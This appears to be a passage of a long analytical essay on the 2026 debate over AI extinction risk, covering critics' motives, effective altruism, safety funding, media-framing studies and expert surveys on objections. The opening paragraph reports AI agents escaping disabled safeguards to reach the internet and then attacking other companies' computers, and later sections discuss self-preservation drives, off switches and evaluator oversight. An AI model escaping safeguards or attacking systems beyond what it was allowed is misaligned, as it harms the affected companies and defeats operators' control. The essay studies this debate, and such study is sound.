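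Ball also relayed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation of the attack, which was that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Ball added that the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. The objection is useful because it identifies a cause that engineers can fix, but it explains how the agents got out better than why they then attacked other companies. Ball's point about the operators also matches the situation Wiener described in 1960, in which people could have stopped a machine if they had noticed in time.

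By October Ball had moved away from such details. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real counter-argument was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing." He argued that the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else could understand, and now seemed to believe it. He agreed with Bender that journalists were too quick to treat anyone in the industry as an expert. They were right that three years of training language models don't make someone an authority on extinction, but if Hubinger's number is wrong, critics can only show that by discussing it.

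### Opposite charges against effective altruism

Over the following weeks, effective altruism drew attacks from the left and the right that were hard to reconcile. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative *Stanford Review*, alleged a premeditated effort, run through political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups, to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Advocacy groups exist to plan and run campaigns to change public opinion, so the allegation is a serious criticism only if the groups hid who was paying or said things they knew to be false.

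On the left, critics thought effective altruism was much too friendly to the industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement as a justification for oligarchy and hoarded wealth. In *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) criticized the movement, as Trump had, but considered AI doomerism among the least of its excesses. Torres (2026), in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, described AI-enabled cyberattacks as potentially catastrophic and warned in the same newsletter that effective altruism was taking over the world.

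Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes effective altruists but is just as worried about AI as they are. He argues that they have grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to machines, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead.

A movement with thousands of members can include both people who want to restrain AI companies and people who work for them, and some members do both. But Wang's charge suggests that members would support a strict law if it came to a vote, while Williams's suggests that they would back away. Their behavior on actual bills would be better evidence of their motives than their opinions about shrimp.

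### Whether safety is a corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, Scott Alexander (2026) calls every version of the alleged plot "clearly false," whether the companies' supposed aim is hype, distraction from present harms or regulatory capture. He argues that experts outside the companies are equally worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

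To support the claim about outside experts, he cites a large survey of researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Bengio, Hinton and several people who gave up jobs to warn about the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars too.

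Many people who don't share in AI companies' profits worry a lot about AI risk, so the worry doesn't depend on a salary from one of those companies. Alexander goes too far when he says that outsiders are "just as" concerned, because his survey mostly covers only one of the two groups he compares. He also describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, though he mentions in the same paragraph that Hinton left Google. People who quit laboratories may have picked up their views from colleagues there, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

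The evidence about the leaders' past is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, he discussed AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. On a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he discussed how to get organizations to cooperate on safety as more of them entered the field. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

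People who held a belief in 2013 cannot have invented it to help a company founded in 2021, but they can still benefit from it and choose when to mention it. Amodei wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He may well be right, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in 2026, and a leader loses less than a challenger when everyone slows down.

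Events gave some support to Alexander's remaining reason, that the plot would be dumb. The alarm in September caused stocks to fall just as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also made Anthropic a target for the White House and helped a senator who wanted to ban the companies' main project. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and they can fail to foresee a political backlash. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a clever plot than against a clumsy one. They are also weak evidence about the milder warnings of earlier years, which may have impressed investors while doing the companies almost no harm.

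Together, Alexander's reasons refute the claim that companies made up the danger. They are much weaker against critics who accept that the warnings are sincere, such as the political communication scholar Dave Karpf. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but finds that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. They would make other companies adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and they leave out Karpf's preferred remedy, in which the Federal Trade Commission holds companies liable for the harm their products cause. Andreessen treated Baptists and bootleggers as separate groups, but on Karpf's account a single chief executive can be both.

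Karpf's best evidence concerns the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires it, and he expects Anthropic's evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. He asks who would pay them, and predicts that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

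Amodei has a partial answer, because in his essay he also asks governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators. That requirement still wouldn't give the evaluators independent pay or the power to stop anything. The dispute is now about salaries, access and legal authority, which a legislature can settle without determining Amodei's motives.

Knowing what Anthropic is prepared to lose would also help in judging its motives. Karpf observes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it is a real sacrifice, though a fairly small one for a company in the lead.

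### Who pays for the warnings

Philanthropy pays for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. This is a separate matter from corporate profit, because a foundation doesn't sell more software by funding warnings. But it can make a few people's opinions sound like many, for example when one donor supports a research institute, a policy group and a journalist's fellowship that all publish the same concern. The recipients may all be honest, because the donor may have chosen people who already agreed.

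Some people also have both charitable and financial ties to AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to establish two of the best-known centers that study existential risk, and he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has an obvious reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but he had expressed concern about AI before the company was founded, and neither fact shows whether he is right about the risk.

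Funding matters most where outsiders have to rely on somebody's judgment, as with METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. These objections are serious if METR reports that a model is safe enough to release, but they matter less when it publishes records of what agents did to Hugging Face's computers, because Hugging Face can compare them with its own.

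### The skeptics' interests

Yandle's story leaves out the licensed bar owner, who loses money if the alcohol law passes and may oppose it in the name of liberty. Some people in the AI debate are in the same position. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and funds political groups that oppose regulating them. Jensen Huang, who has tried to spread a more positive message about AI, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. A Democratic donor who told Axios that what effective altruists say about safety is "bullshit" had invested in an AI company. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

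In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), the watchdog campaigner Tyler Johnston collected posts from X and traced much of the reaction against Coxon and Amodei to accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm, a popular technology podcast and industry-backed groups such as Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). He concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

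Johnston sides with the safety advocates, and his evidence that the attacks on them were coordinated is weaker than his evidence that the attackers had interests at stake. The attacks spiked right after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay, but so did every other kind of comment on AI. Johnston also found skeptics with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left who dismissed the fears as company hype. If a critic of capitalism and an investor posted the same objection on the same day, they probably didn't plan it together.

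Leading the Future also complicates the claim that AI companies want regulation. One of its main backers is Brockman, the OpenAI president who in Hedley's account kept asking how the company would win. OpenAI's chief executive has asked Congress to consider licenses, while Brockman helps pay for a campaign against strict rules. This difference within one company makes it hard to say what "the AI industry" as a whole gains from talk of extinction.

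## What measurements of news and social media show

Researchers have to count words and themes in large collections of articles and posts to find out how often people answer a claim about AI risk with a film reference, a joke or an accusation. Existing counts show fairly well how much people talk about AI and how worried they sound, but are much worse at separating technical from cultural framing.

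### Thirty years of one newspaper

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid crowd workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage rose sharply from 2009, and the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI grew to more than three times its level in the 1980s.

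That increase rests on only 231 paragraphs, fewer than eight a year. A paragraph counted if at least one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs didn't express that concern. At a similar error rate, about 45 of the 231 paragraphs wouldn't express concern about loss of control.

Fast and Horvitz's definition of concern about control causes a bigger problem, because its examples are "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". An article about Omohundro's chess robot and a review of a *Terminator* sequel could therefore both count. But they also tracked the subject keywords attached to articles, and the link between AI and "science fiction" peaked in the early 1990s, long before the recent rise in concern about control. This suggests that the later concern wasn't just a by-product of writing about films,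 although some of the keywords they list applied to as few as two AI articles.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It uses 49,120 sentences that mention AI, taken from 5,846 articles on 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*.

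Software then labeled the sentences with *semantic frames*. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a template for a kind of situation, with slots for the participants. For example, the word "warning" triggers the Warning frame, which has slots for the speaker and the topic. Semantic frames are much narrower than technical or cultural framings. The researchers selected the frames related to danger, and two annotators read 400 of the sentences that contained these frames, half from each period. The ranges in the table give the two annotators' separate results.

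| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

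The Warning frame's share of all frames also tripled. But the number of alarming articles grew mostly because there were more articles about AI overall. By these figures, articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377, more than sevenfold, while their share of AI articles rose by only about a fifth. People who read the news in general would have come across far more warnings than before, even though the tone of AI news changed only moderately.

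The doubling of unspecified threats matters most for the quality of debate. When a sentence mentions "AI risk" without explaining how the harm would happen, readers have to imagine it, and films are an obvious source. The flat last row suggests that journalists didn't turn from chatbots to superintelligence, at least in relative terms. The annotators found that the increase in references to danger came largely from particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse.

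Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to prove that ChatGPT caused these changes. Their later period also includes the pause letter of March 2023, which itself prompted many warnings. They excluded paywalled newspapers and sentences that didn't name AI. The software also can't distinguish journalists who take a warning seriously from those who report it to mock it.

### Whether the press is alarmist

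Researchers disagree about the overall tone of AI news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing." In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that coverage in three leading American dailies was cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), in a report on generative AI, found a mostly positive tone in mainstream media and a more alarmist one in unverified sources. The full title of *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes a change "from concern to optimism" after ChatGPT, the opposite of what Ryazanov and colleagues found in English-language coverage.

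Some of this disagreement probably has more to do with newspapers than with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied coverage from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, as if it were a story, and judge whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive. For comparison, they did the same with 4,000 articles that appeared in the search results but weren't mainly about AI.

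North American newspapers drew cautionary morals 15.1 percentage points more often than the others. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' overall negativity, the gap shrank to 5 points. About 33 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere, but about 41 percent of the North American comparison articles were also negative. The impression that American newspapers are spreading panic about AI may mainly reflect their negative coverage of most subjects.

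The study provides little evidence about existential risk in particular, because its "caution" category also covers ethics, regulation and other kinds of harm. The two language models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which moral keywords were most common.

### Method, mind and morality

The most ambitious of these projects, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), combined counting with interviews. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analyzed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot," "robot" or "big data," an average of 84 words per article. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen of the 44 interviewees took part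 both times.

To find topics, the researchers represented every word as a long list of numbers, which placed words used in similar contexts close together in a shared space. An algorithm then found directions in this space that could be combined to represent the words' meanings. The researchers labeled each direction after reading the words nearest to it.

The words nearest to the Twitter topic labeled "Existential Risk" are "take over," "destroy," "utopia," "singularity" and "wipe out." These mostly describe outcomes, and none refers to a system's goals or to switching it off. The newspaper topic "Dystopia" consists of "dystopian," "dystopian future" and three spellings of "science fiction." So newspapers seem to use the language of dystopia and science fiction in much the same places when they discuss AI. But this kind of model can't distinguish a writer who compares a warning to a film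 from one who objects to the comparison. The labels can also mislead. The topic "X-risk Campaigns" includes "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons," which seem to fit the movement against killer robots better than worry about superintelligence.

The interviews are more informative about what people meant. Combining them with the topics, Anthis and colleagues describe three debates about AI.

The debate about method is over whether to build AI from the top down, with rules written by human experts, or from the bottom up, by letting a system learn from data. Of the three debates, it is the closest to technical framing. Diana, a data scientist (all names are pseudonyms), complained in 2023 that people had lost interest in cause and effect and only wanted to predict, and that nobody could evaluate large language models with hard science. Darius, another data scientist, expected developers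 to keep pushing for scale "whether that's good or bad." The same description of the technology can support opposite conclusions. The researchers suggest that if abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them, some people will fear unpredictable behavior, while investors may hope for the next unexpected ability.

On the question of mind, people disagree about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought in 2023 that AI systems probably had no "overarching goal." If that were also true of future systems, it would be a serious technical objection to the loss-of-control argument. But it was easier to believe of the chatbots of 2023 than of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Raymond, arguing for caution, said sarcastically that people planned to invent something more powerful than themselves and then enslave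 it.

Charles, a consultant, used science fiction to explain what he hoped for. His example was *Star Trek*, where Captain Kirk taps his collar and gives the computer an order. The danger he had in mind was dependence, as in the film *WALL-E*, where humans have become "slaves to technology," rather than a machine that resists shutdown. He wasn't mocking anyone, so a researcher who treated every mention of a film as ridicule would misread him.

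The moral debate centers on whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Participants who wanted caution or regulation talked about racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. Deepak, a data scientist in India, compared AI companies to the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back, ruining the local textile industry. Many other participants favored unrestricted development, and some of them thought ethical questions were already settled or had nothing to do with the technology. "I think I already have my ethics covered," said Richard, a researcher. Participants tended to emphasize either the benefits or the risks, seldom both.

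Words like "catastrophic" put off Sergio, a software engineer, before he had considered an argument. When people use them, he said, "I switch off completely, you know. I can't take things seriously." This is only one man's account, but it is useful for understanding dismissal because people rarely describe their own dismissals so frankly.

Commentators often divide people who worry about AI into a safety camp, concerned with losing control of future systems, and an ethics camp, concerned with present harms, but Anthis and colleagues include both bias and dystopia on their slow-down side. Citing other people's research, they suggest that concern about one risk may even increase concern about others. This would count against the *distraction argument*, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention from harms AI causes now, but their own data can't test the suggestion.

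They also explain how a warning could help the companies it is meant to restrain. People simplify messages as they pass them on, so "superintelligence is coming, and we need strict rules" can become "superintelligence is coming," which excites investors. Their example is Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky, an advocate of slowing down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This explanation is more plausible than the usual hype argument because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. It is still an interpretation, since the researchers did not measure the effects of any frame.

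The interviews have other limits. The researchers recruited participants from the LinkedIn attendee lists of AI events. About three quarters were men, and half lived in the United States. The sample may represent experienced, well-connected AI professionals reasonably well, but not the public. One researcher coded all the transcripts.

### Classifying the arguments by hand

In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguished four narratives:

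- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
- **Effective accelerationism:** the benefits of rapid development far outweigh the risks, and the existential risk is close to zero.
- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, unequal access and environmental damage are more pressing, and talk of extinction distracts from them.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should address both kinds of risk together.

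*Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from a co-author's university, the Hertie School, adds that news coverage of AI surged in 2023 and that 46 percent of articles about generative AI were negative. That percentage measures tone, not how common each narrative is. The four types are the main ones that Gilardi and colleagues say they "currently see."

Of the three alternatives to the existential risk narrative, only accelerationism flatly contradicts its central claim. Proponents of the third narrative call the claim speculative but argue mainly about priorities. None of the four narratives clearly covers the reply that AI companies are advertising, or that the whole idea comes from a film. A count based on this list would therefore miss many of the replies that change the subject.

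In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) did look for those themes in British newspaper articles about existential risk published in the six months after ChatGPT's release. She used critical discourse analysis, which examines an article's wording, then how people produced and read it, and finally the social structures around it. She added articles until new ones raised no new themes. She concludes that the news media help to construct technological myths, and that economic and social factors influence the story.

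This kind of close reading can catch a metaphor or an absent point of view that software would miss. Horváthová's reading can't show how often either occurs, because she chose articles for their variety. She also defined existential risk broadly enough to include discussion of autonomous weapons. The title of her thesis is an example of cultural framing, and she openly says that her left-wing politics and distrust of corporate power influenced her questions, which were about who promotes the idea of existential risk and whose voices are missing. Those questions are reasonable, but answering them doesn't show whether the danger is a myth.

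In her pilot study, articles that contained the right keywords often mentioned existential risk only in passing, and a single event could dominate the headlines for months. A large rise in keyword counts may therefore reflect one news story that many papers repeated.

### Counting attacks in September 2026

In early 2025, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of news from several countries, noted that researchers had not yet explored how political the debate over AI risk was becoming. During the backlash of September 2026, Johnston made a rough attempt to measure this for the newsletter *Model Republic*. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared. All nine had existed before Coxon's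 resignation, and each spiked after it.

Johnston names four of the nine: that effective altruism is a "doomer cult," that AI safety belongs to the "woke left," that the testing organization METR deserves criticism, and that existing liability laws can replace new regulation. The fourth is an argument about policy, and criticism of METR can also be substantive, but none of the four is about how AI systems behave. However, Johnston was searching for attacks, so his collection would probably not have included a post that calmly questioned whether AI agents have stable goals.

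Johnston selected accounts that were promoting the narrative he wanted to study, so his data can't show what share of all skeptics attacked people's motives or what share had ties to the industry. To show that somebody had organized the attacks, he would need to choose accounts in advance and compare their reactions with how the same people react to other big news.

*Model Republic* also has a position in the dispute, since Johnston sides with the safety advocates and suspects an industry push behind the backlash. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) made a similar allegation about more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston may have been right both times, and he says that well-funded groups warning about AI also deserve skepticism. But he didn't run the same search on those groups, which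 were also posting a great deal that month.

### Shifts within a conversation

None of these studies measures a shift from technical to cultural framing within a single conversation. Fast and Horvitz's workers read separate paragraphs, and Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed separate sentences. Anthis and colleagues modeled short extracts and individual posts, and Johnston counted posts by day. All four therefore separated what people wrote from what they were responding to. The 57 interviews were real conversations, but the interviewer supplied most of the topics.

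The overall mix of posts can change without anyone changing the subject. Suppose that one week people write 100 posts about how AI agents behave and 20 about the motives of those who warn about them, and the next week they write 100 and 200. The share of posts about motives has risen from 17 to 67 percent, but the people who were discussing agents may still be doing so among themselves while newcomers argue about motives.

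A researcher could measure the shift directly by taking a random sample of posts that make a technical claim about AI risk and following the replies in order. Coders who didn't know the purpose of the study would mark whether each reply addressed the claim, and whether anyone returned to it after the subject changed. Repeating the study with technical claims about another subject, such as vaccines or nuclear power, would show whether the debate about AI is unusual.

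## Which objections people produce

People who reject a claim about AI risk may have different versions of it in mind. Someone who pictures a machine from a film like *The Terminator* will naturally ask why it would hate us, or say that people could switch it off. Someone who has followed the argument about goals and subgoals is more likely to object that nobody can build a superintelligence, that it is a century away, or that engineers will correct faults gradually as systems improve. If this pattern is real, the framing people encounter partly determines which objections they raise.

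The pattern is hard to test because the same words can express either kind of objection. "Switch it off" may describe the last scene of a film, but it can also be shorthand for the technical argument that AI systems run on chips, electricity and data centers that people own, and that a system could hardly take over all of these unnoticed. "Why would it hate us?" also has a serious version, LeCun's argument that a machine that didn't evolve has no source for a drive to dominate. Researchers therefore need to know the reasons behind an objection, and ideally what the person had just heard, but they have mostly recorded only the objections.

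### A catalog of objections

Yampolskiy (2021) sorted about 35 objections into six categories in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is not neutral on the subject, since he believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

Five of the objections concern priorities, for example that superintelligence is too far away or that present harms matter more. Thirteen are technical, including that superintelligence is impossible, that AI can remain a mere tool, and that people can always turn it off. The rest concern safety research (nobody can do it before there is a superintelligence to experiment on), ethics (smarter beings deserve to win), supposed bias (safety researchers don't write code) and miscellaneous points (regulation will prevent the problem).

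Most of these objections respond to the technical claim. Only two of the technical objections clearly respond to the film version, namely that AI can't be conscious and that it has no body with which to hurt anyone. The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on consciousness or a body. Yampolskiy points out that a system with internet access could hire people to act for it. He includes "AI risk is science fiction" only in a list of objections left for later work. But he suspects that sensational news coverage has given many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion," so that any mention of AI risk reminds them of Hollywood. He offers no evidence for this, but if he is right, films could lead people to dismiss AI risk even when their stated objections don't mention films.

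A list like this can't show how often people raise each objection. Yampolskiy's replies are usually a few sentences long and vary in quality. He answers "turn it off" by pointing out that nobody can switch off computer viruses. The comparison is fair for a program that has already copied itself widely, but a virus runs on an ordinary laptop, while the largest AI models need racks of specialized chips and so can run in fewer places. He also writes that a "sharp mind" will find it difficult to study the best literature on AI risk and stay unconvinced. This attributes disagreement to ignorance, but LeCun knew the argument and rejected it.

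### What AI researchers say when asked

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and the risks from advanced systems. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented each researcher with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for a response, so their objections are at least partly replies to the technical claim.

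Severin Field used 42 of these interviews to design a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field had a language model extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned the nine most common into statements, some of which supported concern about AI risk. The table shows how many of the surveyed AI experts agreed with each statement.

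| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
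| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The off switch was among the objections from Gates's interviewees, even though they had heard the technical argument. This counts against the simplest version of the pattern, in which only people thinking of films raise that objection. Some interviewees may have pictured a film anyway, while others may have meant the serious version of the objection. The survey can't distinguish the two because its statement about turning off "our AIs" doesn't specify which AIs, and the statement is much more plausible for a chatbot than for a superintelligence.

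Another statement, that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge," blurs the difference between the films and the technical claim. The wording fits a film in which a computer wakes up and wants to live. In Omohundro's argument, these drives don't emerge spontaneously; the system protects itself because staying on serves some other goal. Someone who knew the argument well might therefore hesitate to agree with the statement.

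The most common objection with a specific reason was that AGI is too far away, which addresses the technical claim. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. By that definition, the objection has become much less plausible if Alexander is right that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by October 2026.

Some people who called the risks overstated still thought researchers should be concerned. Since 43 percent agreed with the first statement and 77 percent with the second, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

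Field also asked how well the experts knew certain terms. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, as had 70 percent of academics. (The paper's abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of the term, but 21 percent is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) This gap is striking because instrumental convergence is the main technical answer to "why would it hate us?" However, machine learning researchers specialize, and 41 percent of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool used in machine learning. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Since 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, at least 14 percent must have expected them while barely knowing the term.

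Experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more. The term "scalable oversight," for example, means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

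The link between familiarity and concern is only a correlation, and some of the numbers behind it are small. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The 15 percent who knew about scalable oversight and still trusted the off switch were about four people.

Occupation could also produce the link, apart from worried people reading more about safety. About 9 percent of the respondents were safety researchers, who learn these terms at work and probably chose the work because they were worried. Most of them came from a fellowship program that also funded the survey. People's wishes about AGI may matter too. On a five-point scale, people who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and people who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. In either group,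 people's views on the statement may have shaped their wishes, or the reverse.

Field came closest to testing framing directly by giving each respondent one of four texts at random:

- an essay by Russell about alignment
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about AI misuse that avoided both AGI and existential risk

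The respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and none of the texts clearly raised it more than the others. Field thinks people may be defending settled worldviews. A simpler explanation is that only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

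In written comments on what was implausible about the reading, one respondent complained that the writers "extrapolate naively" from a few data points. Another compared the reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from the growing number of transistors on a chip. Both respondents objected to a specific step, extrapolating from trends, and they were probably responding to Aschenbrenner, whose scenario relies on it. A third respondent saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A text that combines vivid writing with explicit reasoning therefore seems able to provoke objections to either its storytelling or its reasoning. However, Field selected these comments for publication and didn't match them to the texts.

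In answer to a separate question about the biggest misconception, one expert named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies." Another named the belief that people can turn off badly behaved AIs, which is a common reply to that film scenario.

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 percent, so the 77 percent who wanted researchers to be concerned are about 85 people. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. If they were, experts in general are less worried than the respondents and even less familiar with the vocabulary.

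### Objections in long interviews

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied a much larger body of speech in *Why They Disagree*. They used episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Fridman usually talks to a guest for two or three hours, and his guests have included many of the best-known people on both sides of the AI debate.

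The researchers had language models do most of the reading, in four steps:

1. Two models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. A third model combined the summaries.
2. The first two models listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated. They labeled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value, and the third model made the final decision.
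3. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed.
4. They marked a clash as a "root" disagreement if it would remain even after the speakers had settled the others.

Each conclusion and its supporting premises form a *reasoning chain*. Two doctoral students compared 200 of these chains with the models' summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the second step was accurate, but it doesn't test the first step, because the students didn't compare the summaries with what the guests had said.

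The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 percent about forecasts, 19.0 percent about facts, 11.1 percent about values and the rest about definitions. Facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements. According to Koçak and colleagues, an earlier project that had opposing experts argue for months also found few moral conflicts and brought the experts little closer together.

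LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes, and neither bases his position on a film. The models found seven clashes between them, four of which depended on one root disagreement about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way, much as they refined the turbojet over decades. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and he compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Their two other root disagreements were over whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual cycle of threats and countermeasures applies when the first failure may leave no chance to recover.

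The high share of causal disagreements doesn't by itself show that the debate was technical. "Men fear AI because it threatens their status" is also a causal claim, but it is about the people who worry, not about AI. The catalog of arguments that Koçak and colleagues compiled is more useful for telling the two framings apart. These are some of the entries on the optimistic side.

| Reason for optimism | Reasoning chains |
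|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 |
| AI didn't evolve, so it lacks threatening drives | 6 |
| Other catastrophes are more credible or more urgent | 5 |
| People can oversee AI, unplug it or use kill switches | 4 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | 2 |
| Talk of doom resembles a religion | 1 |
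| Talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety | 1 |

The last three entries account for 4 of about 100 optimistic chains in the catalog. Objections about feasibility and timing come up more often than objections about the off switch, as one would expect from people answering the technical claim.

The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers in 14 chains, was that a misaligned superintelligence would displace humanity while pursuing its own goals. But in four of their chains, they warned of a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein, which is more chains than those in which speakers blamed fiction for the fear. In six chains, the pessimists argued that their opponents' complacency, denial or motivated reasoning delays work on safety.

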